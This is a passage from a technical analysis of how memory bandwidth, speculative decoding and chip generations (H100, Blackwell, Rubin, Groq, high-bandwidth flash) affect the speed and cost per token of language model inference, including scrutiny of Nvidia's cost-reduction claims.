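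If the main model accepts each token with probability a, and the draft model proposes g tokens at a time, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a)

If speculative decoding proposes four tokens at a time and the acceptance rate is 80 percent, each pass of the large model produces about 3 tokens. Epoch AI assumes that speculative decoding triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size, but total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2 because prefill is no faster. In Erdil's model of Llama 3.1 405B, speculative decoding doubles the speed for each user from 35 to 71 tokens per second but raises the cost per token by 12 percent.

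The gain from speculative decoding shrinks as batches grow, because checking tokens that end up rejected takes computing capacity that could have served other users. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the method in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. On a set of math problems, the speedup for a model with 8 billion parameters fell from 1.73 times at batch size 1 to 1.21 times at batch size 128. Speculative decoding and batching both work by using idle arithmetic units, so their savings do not simply multiply. The exception is a large batch with long contexts, where one reading of each cache serves all the proposed tokens.

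In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested speculative decoding on ten mixture-of-experts models and found that many with small experts gained most at or near batch size 1. Researchers had expected mixtures of experts to benefit less at small batch sizes, because each proposed token may need different experts, requiring more weights to be read. But neighboring tokens often use the same experts. In Kimi K2.5, checking four tokens together takes about 23 experts per layer, compared with 8 for one token and about 30 if the tokens chose independently.

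Based on the amount of weight data read, an 8-bit version of Qwen3-235B should take almost twice as long to check four tokens as to generate one. Ranjan and colleagues measured an increase of only about 12 percent. On an H100, reading the experts uses memory bandwidth more efficiently than attention does, so the extra experts add less time than their size would suggest.

### Bandwidth-bound without full bandwidth

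Decoding for a single user should be the simplest case, because the chip reads every active weight for each token and does little else. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured this case for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs. With a short context, the L4, a cheap chip with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached 81 percent of the speed its memory allows. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth but reached only 27 percent of its own limit.

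Chen attributes the shortfall to the time the CPU takes to start each of the many kernels in a forward pass. Faster GPU memory does not reduce this delay. Chen tested the explanation with CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. This made the H100 1.26 times as fast, but the L4 only 1.03 times as fast.

The result supports the explanation but leaves much of the gap unexplained. After a 1.26-fold speedup, the H100 would still reach only about a third of its peak bandwidth, so other inefficiencies must also be slowing it down. If everything except the memory reads took a fixed time, doubling the bandwidth would shorten each step by only about 17 percent. Commercial services probably do better, because Chen used general-purpose software and programs such as vLLM already record their kernels this way.

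*WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two small models that pass each token through the same layers several times. Huginn-3.5B reached 74 percent of its bandwidth limit, while Ouro-2.6B reached 18 percent because the GPU was idle 65 percent of the time. Recording the kernels made Ouro 2.5 times as fast but Huginn only 3 percent faster.

Narrower number formats can speed up decoding less than expected for the same reason. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 should make bandwidth-bound decoding almost four times as fast. On the L4, Chen found that two common software packages for 4-bit weights cut the time per token from 62 milliseconds to only 59 and 45. A third, with kernels suited to the chip, cut it to 17. The H100 took 12 milliseconds with 16-bit weights, so better software on the cheaper chip closed most of the gap.

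A chip can show high utilization while still being limited by memory bandwidth. The H100's matrix units process 16-bit numbers in blocks of 64 rows, and in decode each conversation fills one row. Siavashi and colleagues found that a batch of 32 on Qwen3-14B produced a utilization reading of about 72 percent, even though half of the rows were empty and waiting for memory was still the main cause of delay. An operator who relied on that reading might buy chips with more FLOP/s and gain very little.

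### When the statement holds

"Decode is bandwidth-bound" is a good description of some workloads and a poor one of others:

| Workload | Main limit |
|---|---|
| One user, a few chips, efficient software | Memory bandwidth, for the weights |
| One user, a small model on a fast chip | Often the delay in starting kernels |
| One user, dozens of chips | Often network delay |
| Many users, long contexts from stored caches | Memory bandwidth, for the caches |
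| Many users, short contexts | Arithmetic, if the network keeps up |
| Many users, long new prompts in the same batch | Arithmetic, mostly from prefill |

Davies and colleagues found few compute-bound cases in their model, one of which was DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts. They studied only decode batches, so their result does not cover systems that mix prefill with decode.

The prices that AI companies charge suggest that decode is often bandwidth-bound in practice. Output tokens typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens, although both take about the same arithmetic. Google's Gemini 3.1 costs 50 percent more for contexts above 200,000 tokens, and Pope takes this as a sign that reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic around that length. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess, that crossover would imply a cache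 of only about 1.7 KB per token, compared with 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. Pope considers that plausible, if a little small. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so they are weak evidence about any particular model.

How much an operator gains from more memory bandwidth depends on whether the users' caches are already stored. Suppose 1,090 users of Kimi K2.6 each have 25,000 tokens of context. If their caches are stored, generating 1,000 tokens for each user takes about 2.4 seconds of memory reads and 0.7 seconds of arithmetic at peak speeds, so doubling the bandwidth would halve the cost at the same hourly price. If the prompts are new, the rack is far beyond its crossover of 130 users, and the extra bandwidth would save almost nothing.

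## How much new chip generations lower the cost per token

When memory reads limit decoding, a new chip makes tokens cheaper only if it reads more bytes per dollar. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, reads more bytes per dollar, but the improvement is far smaller than the 10-fold to 35-fold savings Nvidia advertises. Most of the difference seems to depend on how fast the systems have to serve each user, and some of it on software and cache storage.

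### What memory alone predicts

Rental prices depend heavily on how scarce chips are, so the owner's cost is a better basis for comparing generations. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) put the owner's cost per hour at $1.84 for a GB200, $2.36 for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin GPU, including the purchase price, the data center and electricity. Epoch AI's estimate that the GB200 offers 1.76 times as much peak performance per dollar as the H100 implies that an H100 is about 30 percent cheaper to buy than a GB200. If its other costs are lower in the same proportion, an H100 costs its owner roughly $1.30 per hour.

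| Chip | 16-bit, trillion FLOP/s | Narrowest format, trillion FLOP/s | HBM | Bandwidth | Owner's cost per hour | Petabytes read per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about $1.30 | 9.3 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 10,000 (4-bit) | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | $1.84 | 15.7 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 15,000 (4-bit) | about 280 GB | 8 TB/s | $2.36 | 12.2 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | $3.57 | 19.4 |

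The Rubin speeds and memory figures are NVIDIA's current specifications. The GB200's memory capacity comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*. Its 4-bit speed comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, which reports that Rubin's 4-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's.

Rubin reads 24 percent more bytes per dollar than the GB200 and 59 percent more than the GB300. If memory reads were the only limit and a model used the same number formats on all three chips, a token would cost 19 percent less on Rubin than on the GB200 and 37 percent less than on the GB300. If arithmetic were the only limit, 4-bit work would cost 45 percent less on Rubin than on the GB200 and 35 percent less than on the GB300.

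The GB300 reads fewer bytes per dollar than the GB200, because it costs 28 percent more per hour and has the same bandwidth. The higher price buys more capacity and faster 4-bit arithmetic, which can be worth the extra cost. Converge Digest reports that the GB300 cuts the cost per token by up to a factor of 1.5 for prompts of 128,000 tokens and answers of 8,000, and attributes the reduction to 4-bit arithmetic and faster attention. Prompts that long need a lot of prefill computation, so bandwidth alone is a poor guide to their cost.

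### HBM prices and the 2026 shortage

HBM has been getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson calculate that it cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per unit of capacity and per unit of bandwidth. In contrast, the cost of DDR4, a type of ordinary server memory, fell between 2022 and 2025 to 0.54 times its earlier level per unit of capacity and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth.

Manufacturers increase HBM capacity by stacking more memory dies and making each die denser, but both changes make the stacks harder to produce and package. The first HBM stacks had at most 4 dies, while the newest can have 16. Capacity per die is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson note that a fourfold increase used to take three to six years, but the latest one will take more than ten.

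Memory bandwidth per GPU has kept rising because chip makers use more memory stacks and wider connections. The H100 has five stacks and Blackwell has eight. Rubin also has eight, but its memory, HBM4, has 2,048 data pins per stack instead of 1,024.

Nvidia has changed its memory bandwidth target for Rubin several times. In 2025 it planned for 13 TB/s, and by January 2026 it had raised the target to about 22 TB/s to stay ahead of a competing AMD chip, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). Nvidia's June datasheet still lists 22 TB/s. At the end of October, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported a reduction, and Nvidia's specifications now list 19.2 TB/s. The bandwidth of each GPU's link to the other chips in the rack also fell from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, but the listed FLOP/s did not change.

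Lowering Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13 percent, from 22 TB/s to 19.2 TB/s, removes almost half of its advantage over the GB200 in bytes per dollar, which would have been 42 percent at 22 TB/s. With eight stacks, 22 TB/s requires about 10.7 gigabits per second from every pin, and 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4. Both exceed the 8 gigabits per second that Ma and Patterson list as the maximum for HBM4.

A general memory shortage has added to the cost. Ma and Patterson report that unexpected demand caused the prices of all memory and storage to surge in 2026, although they expect the prices of HBM and ordinary memory to diverge again in the long run. In November, Elmeleegy said supply was still tightening and expected prices to keep rising in the near term. *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that test designs for that later chip have as little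 as 192 GB, no more than a GB200. SemiAnalysis's cost estimates date from July, so later buyers of Rubin systems may pay more.

### Whether arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Ma and Patterson report that arithmetic speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. In Patel's interview, Reiner Pope says the ratio between the two has been fairly stable. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and number formats. Ma and Patterson count 64-bit operations, which language models do not use, while Pope compares chips from the A100 to the B100 and adjusts for the width of the numbers.

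The adjusted ratio is the hardware part of the break-even batch size. For ordinary dense matrices, the listed speeds give:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 153 | – | – |
| H100 | 295 | 295 | – |
| GB200 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| GB300 | 312 | 312 | 469 |
| Rubin | 208 | 456 | 456 |

Pope's figure of 300 does not fit Rubin. Rubin's ratio is 46 percent higher than the GB200's in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but a third lower at 16 bits. Moving from 16-bit numbers on an A100 in 2020 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin in 2026 tripled the ratio, a rise of about 20 percent a year. Ma and Patterson's 64-bit figures give a rise of 17 percent a year, so the trend they describe has continued, with a pause between the H100 and the GB200.

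The ratio would be even higher, 651, with the 50,000 trillion FLOP/s that Nvidia advertises for 4-bit inference on Rubin. That figure assumes sparse arithmetic, in which the chip sets two of every four values in a matrix to zero and skips them. Rubin can do this to intermediate results such as attention scores while the model runs. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has published no data on how much this reduces accuracy. Some of Nvidia's comparisons still depend on sparse arithmetic. According to a footnote in its June datasheet, a projected tenfold gain for its eight-GPU Rubin server compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with dense arithmetic on the B200.

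For Kimi K2.6, the higher dense ratio raises the break-even point from almost 10,000 conversations on a GB200 to about 14,000 on Rubin.

One new feature of Rubin works in the opposite direction. The chip can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, with one table for every 512 weights, and look up the values during the multiplication. This takes 3.125 bits per weight, including the tables. The weights of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would shrink from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 GB. The multiplication runs at 8-bit speed, so the ratio falls to 178. Whether models stay accurate enough in this format will depend on how developers choose the tables and which layers they leave in wider formats.

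### One model on 72 chips

The largest increase in the bandwidth available to a single model came from connecting more chips. Nvidia's Hopper systems join 8 GPUs with its fastest links, while the GB200 and GB300 racks join 72, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights*. Eight H100s can together read 26.8 TB/s from memory, and 72 GB200s can read 576 TB/s, or 21.5 times as much. Each GB200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100, and the rack links 9 times as many chips. Rubin raises the total to about 1,380 TB/s with the same number of chips.

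Connecting 72 chips saves money because they can share one copy of the weights, whereas nine separate groups of 8 each have to store and read their own. It doesn't make each byte cheaper, since 72 chips cost nine times as much as 8.

How much a rack of 72 GB200s saves over a group of 8 depends on how fast each user needs tokens. Kimi K2.6 has 500 GB of weights, which the group reads in 7.8 milliseconds and the rack reads in 0.9. At 50 tokens per second for each user, the step that generates each token can take 20 milliseconds, which leaves the group 12.2 milliseconds for reading caches and the rack 19.1. The rack can therefore serve about 1.6 times as many users per chip. At 100 tokens per second, the remaining times are 2.2 and 9.1 milliseconds, and the rack can serve 4.2 times as many. At 125 tokens per second, the group has almost no time left, and the rack can serve 38 times as many.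 These figures assume peak bandwidth and no network delay.

Some models also need the larger domain to fit in memory. The 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 would fill nearly all of the 1,536 GB in a server with eight B200s, leaving hardly any room for caches, while a GB200 rack has 13,800 GB.

### The tenfold claim

In July 2026 Nvidia said that its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack produces tokens at about one-tenth the cost of a GB200 rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Nvidia bases the claim on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers, and limits it to "highly interactive" use. The company had promised the same tenfold reduction in January, months before anyone published measurements of the finished hardware.

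The first such measurements came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips. It ran DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, on both racks, using 4-bit numbers, speculative decoding and separate machines for prefill and decode. At the same speed per user, Rubin generated up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt.

Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's data, which they had not verified, with results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark suite for inference. They noticed that CoreWeave's GB200 results dated from 2025. Operators had much better software for that system by July 2026, and could also buy the GB300. Against these newer baselines Rubin's lead was considerably smaller:

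| Tokens/s per user | Tokens per megawatt, against GB200 in 2025 | Tokens per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 | Tokens per dollar, against GB200 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3× at low speeds | about 2× | about 1.5× |
| 150 | about 10× | between 2× and 4× | between 1.5× and 3× |
| 200 | about 6× | about 4× | about 3× |
| 300 | GB200 too slow | 5.4× | GB200 too slow |

At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, Rubin produces about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200 with current software, which lowers the cost per token by about a third. The specifications explain this result well, since it lies between Rubin's advantages in bandwidth per dollar (1.24 times) and 4-bit arithmetic per dollar (1.80 times).

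The tenfold figure applies at about 150 tokens per second, which Ibarra and colleagues describe as roughly 50 percent faster than the fast modes AI companies now sell for frontier models. Even at that speed, much of the gain came from improvements that Blackwell owners also received. Rubin's lead over a current GB300 is only 2-fold to 4-fold, so Blackwell systems had improved by a factor of 2.5 to 5 in about a year. The GB300's extra memory and computing power account for some of that improvement, but software probably accounts for more.

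Very fast answers are still expensive on the new hardware. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about 96,000 output tokens per second per megawatt. With 290 to 400 GPUs per megawatt, depending on how tightly the operator manages power, the owner pays $3 to $4 per million tokens.

CoreWeave's test may understate what Rubin can do. Ibarra and colleagues think DeepSeek R1 is too small to benefit fully from Rubin's memory, and that Rubin's advantage would be larger in long agent sessions than with single prompts of 8,000 tokens. CoreWeave also used an engineering sample with early software. Rubin can run the kernels that engineers wrote for Blackwell, but they still have to tune those kernels for the new chip.

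### Why the gap widens with speed

When an older chip is close to its maximum speed per user, a chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth can serve far more than 2.4 times as many users. Epoch AI's fitted values for Kimi are 30 percent of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. At those values, a GB200 rack also needs 2.9 milliseconds per step to read the weights of Kimi K2.6, so without speculative decoding it cannot exceed 127 tokens per second for any user. Rubin needs 1.2 milliseconds and can reach 161 tokens per second. The time left in each step determines how many users' caches the rack can read, and a GB200 rack running near its limit has little time left.

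If Rubin has the same fixed delay and the same percentage of peak bandwidth, and each user has a cache of 265 MB, the racks can serve:

| Tokens/s per user | Users, GB200 | Users, Rubin | Ratio of users | Ratio of tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,700 | 16,400 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 5,900 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 120 | 290 | 3,300 | 12 | 6 |
| 130 | none | 2,300 | – | – |

The hardware is the same in every row. Rubin's advantage grows with speed because the GB200 has less and less time to read its users' caches, and the ratio increases without limit as the speed approaches 127 tokens per second from below. A company that reports savings of "up to" some factor can therefore get almost any number by choosing the speed.

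The savings from switching to the newer rack depend on the speed a service needs. In this example, a coding service that wants to offer 120 tokens per second would pay about six times as much per token on the older rack. A service that needs only 60 tokens per second would save just a third by switching.

Shorter fixed delays make an even bigger difference near the limit. If Rubin lost 3 milliseconds per step instead of 5, it could serve about 22 times as many users as the GB200 at 120 tokens per second, but only 3.4 times as many at 60. The 3-millisecond figure is invented, though Rubin has features that reduce such delays. Ibarra and colleagues report that its chips exchange fewer messages when they send data to each other, and that it needs less preparation to switch from one expert's weights to another's. They do not expect the delay in reading memory to shrink.

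### The thirtyfold claim for agents

Nvidia's largest claims concern AgentX, a newer InferenceX test that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced in *AgentX* in August. The test replays 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In each replay, the context grows and the session pauses for tools as they did originally. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only 413 tokens of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns and can be read from a cache.

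In its own test, NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on the GB300, at 160 tokens per second per user. Koparkar reports a cost per token up to 35 times lower, and in November Elmeleegy reported up to 30 times as many tokens per dollar. Rubin reads only 1.6 times as many bytes per dollar as the GB300, which leaves a factor of about 19 in the 30-fold gain per dollar unexplained.

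Narrower number formats probably explain little of Rubin's lead over the GB300, because both chips support Nvidia's 4-bit format. They matter a great deal in comparisons with Hopper, which cannot calculate with fewer than 8 bits. Storing the KV cache in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory traffic for caches, but this widens Rubin's lead only if the GB300 did not also use a 4-bit cache.

HBM capacity explains even less, because it rose by only about 3 percent. Capacity does matter in AgentX. Quilici and colleagues compared eight B200s with eight B300s, which have 50 percent more HBM. The B300s had room for about twice as many cached tokens (43 million against 22 million), because the weights take up the same space on both. The B300s served 384 sessions at once with 91 percent of their input already cached in HBM, whereas the B200s served 196 sessions with 73 percent. Even so, the two servers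 produced a similar number of tokens per dollar.

Rubin has more room for caches outside HBM. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) calculates that a Rubin rack has three times as much CPU memory as a GB300 rack and twice the bandwidth between CPUs and GPUs. An operator can keep a session's cache in CPU memory while the agent waits for a tool. With 88,000 tokens of input, if the share found in the cache falls from 95 to 90 percent, the number left for prefill doubles from 4,400 to 8,800. In one test with DeepSeek V4, moving caches to CPU memory gave 82 percent more output than discarding and recomputing them. If the GB300 rack ran short of cache space in Nvidia's test and Rubin did not, this might explain a factor of about two in Rubin's advantage.

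Software could account for a similar or larger share. The AgentX project has led to dozens of improvements in open-source inference programs, and some raised output substantially without new hardware. One program recompiled its kernels for almost every new context length, and fixing that raised output by 27 percent. A scheduling change that stopped new prompts from holding up ongoing answers raised output by 141 percent, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. Nvidia's engineers tuned both systems in their comparison, and any difference in how well they tuned each one would affect the result.

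The rest of the difference probably comes mostly from the speed at which Nvidia compared the systems. In CoreWeave's simpler test, Rubin's lead over the GB300 grew from 2-fold to 5.4-fold when only the speed changed, and it was largest at the highest speed the GB300 could reach. If 160 tokens per second is similarly close to the GB300's limit for long agent sessions, a factor of 30 is plausible but not typical.

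Better software could also change that limit. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, a program that combines the whole decode step into one continuously running kernel. With TileRT, a single B200 server ran GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, at up to 500 tokens per second per user, about three times as fast as a GB300 rack with ordinary software. If similar software let the GB300 serve DeepSeek V4 Pro comfortably at 160 tokens per second, Rubin's lead at that speed would shrink.

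### Hopper, AMD and Google's TPUs

Comparisons with older chips tend to show larger gains. Nvidia reports that the GB300 produces up to 40 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, when prompts and answers have fixed lengths. On AgentX, it produces up to 15 times as many with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 80 times as many with Kimi K3. Nvidia says the GB300's cost per token on AgentX is as low as a tenth of the H200's.

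Blackwell also had a wide lead in Quilici and colleagues' own tests. On Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, the B300 produced 12 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100. AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts how many coding agents a system can support above a minimum speed. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 only 1.4. Here too, the minimum speed heavily penalizes the slower chip.

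Part of the 80-fold difference is due to missing software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that Hopper would need its own kernels to run Kimi K3 quickly, and nobody has written them. An owner of H200s could narrow the gap by investing in software.

A larger scale-up domain does not always lower the cost per token. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, servers with eight B200s or B300s produced more tokens per dollar than the 72-chip racks. A model of that size fits easily on a few chips. On the racks, the program that assigns requests to GPUs could become the bottleneck, and the racks lacked well-tuned kernels for spreading the model across more GPUs.

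Results for AMD's MI355X give some support to Jensen Huang's argument that the wrong chips are a bad deal even if they are free. With the open-source program SGLang, GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second cost up to five times as much on the MI355X as on Nvidia's chips. Quilici and colleagues calculate that Nvidia would still be cheaper if AMD gave its chips away and operators paid only for power and hosting. But with AMD's own inference software, ATOM, the MI355X was cheaper than the GB300 over part of the range. SemiAnalysis lists costs at three operating points. The GB300 is cheaper at two ($0.037 against $0.043 and $0.067 against $0.073 per million tokens), and the MI355X is cheaper at the third ($0.096 against $0.115).

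Google's TPUs would be the most interesting comparison, since Google does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. In July, Ibarra and colleagues expected Google to submit results for its seventh-generation TPU within a couple of months, but by late August Quilici and colleagues expected them only later in the year. TPUs may do particularly well at high speeds per user, because the delay on Blackwell's links is several times that on the TPU's links.

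## Chips and memory designed for decoding

At ordinary speeds, a token costs about a third less on Rubin than on a current Blackwell system. Both depend on HBM. Other designs replace HBM, add to it, or move the arithmetic closer to the memory. They all trade capacity against bandwidth, and a simple way to compare them is by how long a chip takes to read its whole memory once.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
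|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on one Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 ms |
| DRAM stacked on a processor (hypothetical) | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 1.2 ms |
| HBM4 on one Rubin GPU (current specification) | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash (planned) | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 310 ms |
| Ordinary DRAM on one Skymizer HTX-301 card | 512 GB | 0.8 TB/s | 630 ms |

A service that gives each user 50 tokens per second has 20 milliseconds for each decode step. Rubin can read its entire memory in that time. A flash stack can read about 33 GB, or 6 percent of its contents, so most of its capacity is useful only for data the model doesn't need at every step. The Groq chip could read its entire memory thousands of times, but it holds only a thousandth of Kimi K2.6's weights.

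### Weights in on-chip memory

SRAM is the fast memory that chip makers build into the processor. It has very high bandwidth but takes up a lot of chip area per bit. Groq spreads a model over many small chips, while Cerebras makes one giant chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Yuan and Long calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) that DeepSeek-R1, at about 400 GB in a 4-bit format, would need about 1,700 of Groq's older chips or nine Cerebras wafers just to fit. Ma and Patterson think relying on SRAM alone was plausible when the two companies started a decade ago. Language models then grew too large for SRAM alone, and both companies had to add DRAM outside the chip.

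Nvidia has since hired most of Groq's staff and now sells Groq's chips in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), the rack has 256 chips with 128 GB of SRAM, a combined bandwidth of 40,000 TB/s and 315 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s. For a dense model, that gives a break-even batch size of about 4, compared with 295 on an H100, so the rack can keep its arithmetic units busy with very little batching. But Kimi K2.6's weights would fill four racks, and Kimi K3's would fill twelve.

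Nvidia therefore divides the work between Rubin GPUs and Groq chips. The GPUs handle prefill and the attention step of decode, keeping the KV caches for attention in HBM, and the Groq chips do most of the rest. The system works on several small batches at once so that one type of chip can calculate while the other waits for data. Each rack also contains 12 TB of ordinary DRAM, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*.

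In August 2026 NVIDIA announced that the LPX was in full production and that the cloud company Nebius would be the first to offer it. In a test by Artificial Analysis, the rack generated 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, at a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. Each token took about 290 microseconds. Reading the whole model at the rack's full bandwidth would take less than 2 microseconds, even at 2 bytes per weight, so reading weights effectively no longer limits speed for this model. Nearly all the time must go to other things, such as communication, attention and waiting for earlier layers.

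Combining Groq chips with GPUs does not make tokens cheap. Nvidia's own performance curves, as ServeTheHome describes them, show up to a fivefold gain at the highest speeds per user, but total output per watt falls as more of the work moves to the Groq chips. Using only GPUs remains the most efficient choice when users can wait. Nvidia advertises ten times as much revenue per watt from the combined system, but this projection assumes customers will pay more for faster tokens.

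### How far faster memory goes

Davies and colleagues compared these kinds of memory in a model they call LIMINAL. It takes the larger of arithmetic time and memory time, as the roofline model does, and adds the delay each time the chips have to exchange results:

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exchange delays

LIMINAL assumes that each exchange of data between chips takes 1.5 microseconds in large systems. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with three exchanges each, which add 567 microseconds per token. For 128 chips that each have 4 TB/s of bandwidth, LIMINAL estimates 776 tokens per second for a single user. By the same formula, chips with 18 TB/s would reach about 1,400 and chips with 30 TB/s about 1,500. Even with infinitely fast memory, the time spent on exchanges would limit the speed to 1,760.

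Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware can reach more than 2,000 tokens per second per user. Llama 3 70B reaches that speed with existing HBM, while larger models need faster memory and fast exchanges. The researchers think 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms. At that speed, Llama 3 405B would have 100 microseconds to complete the 378 exchanges each token needs. Even if reading memory and doing arithmetic took no time, each exchange would have to finish in 0.26 microseconds.

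This supports Ma and Patterson's case for lower-latency networks. They suggest layouts in which messages pass through fewer switches, switches that add up partial results in transit, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM.

LIMINAL also found a cost advantage for DRAM. At low speeds per user, DRAM systems produced almost ten times as many tokens per watt as SRAM-only systems, even for the smallest model. A wafer-scale chip did better than DRAM only at very high speeds with a small model and a short context. Davies and colleagues used tokens per watt as a stand-in for tokens per dollar and did not price the chips, so the size of the advantage in dollars is uncertain. They work at Nvidia, which mostly sells chips with DRAM, but Nvidia's curves for the Groq rack show the same trade-off.

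### Processors closer to the memory

Another way to get more bandwidth is to shorten the path between memory and arithmetic. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory, which puts small processors on the memory die itself, from processing-near-memory, which puts them on a separate die close by. Processing-in-memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix have built examples of, uses the least power to move data. It offers 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing-near-memory.

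Ma and Patterson still prefer to keep processors and memory on separate dies in data centers, mainly because of the software. A processor inside a memory die works on its own bank of 32 to 64 MB, so programmers have to cut the model into small pieces that rarely need each other's data. Kimi K2.6's weights would have to be split into at least 7,800 such pieces. A processor on a nearby die can work with 16 to 32 GB, so the same weights would need only 16 to 32 pieces. Logic made with a DRAM process is also slower and uses more power, and it takes up space that could hold data. Buyers would also lose the low prices of mass-produced memory. Davies and colleagues likewise found that processing-in-memory could not compete for large-scale serving.

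The most ambitious version of processing-near-memory stacks the processor and memory dies. In today's chips, the connections to memory run along the edge of the processor, which limits their number. Stacking allows vertical connections across the whole surface. The easier option is to put processors in the base die that already sits under every HBM stack. This leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of 2 to 3. A custom design with more connections would also raise bandwidth.

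Stacked chips are harder to cool because they have less surface area for the power they use. Decode needs little arithmetic, so designers could run the processors slowly to limit the heat. Capacity is also a problem, since the stacked chip in LIMINAL has 36 GB and Kimi K2.6 would need 14 of them to hold its weights, before storing any caches. The stacked designs that Ma and Patterson cite are still research proposals and an AMD concept, so there is little evidence about what they would cost.

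### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives (SSDs), stores far more data per die than DRAM. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies as HBM stacks DRAM dies and reads from many places at once. Ma and Patterson give these approximate figures:

| | One HBF stack | One HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1.64 TB/s | 1.64 TB/s |
| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
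| Read delay | thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Bytes per read | 4,096 | 32 |
| Write endurance | low | high |

The bandwidth in the HBF column is a target. To reach it, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, a stack would need 400 sections that each deliver a 4 KB page every microsecond. With existing flash technology, they project about 0.35 TB/s. The memory makers Sandisk and SK Hynix published the first specification in August 2026. It defines three speed grades, from about 0.4 to 3 TB/s, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*.

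Because of the read delay, the system has to request data well before the processor needs it. That is easy when the layers run in a fixed order, but a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts only when a token reaches the layer. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) simulated a controller that tracks which data the processor is reading and fetches the next large block early. The simulated system produced tokens 6.2 times as fast as an earlier HBF design that followed a schedule fixed in advance.

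Endurance is a bigger restriction. Flash has to erase a block before rewriting it, and even the most durable cells, which store one bit each, last only about 100,000 cycles. *FlashAccel* (2026) translates this into about 55 cycles per day over five years. For a 512 GB stack, that is an average of 0.33 GB written per second, enough to store the caches of about 4,700 new tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3. Reading causes some wear too. Oliveira and colleagues note that reads gradually disturb neighboring cells, so a controller has to copy a block to a fresh location after 100,000 to a million reads.

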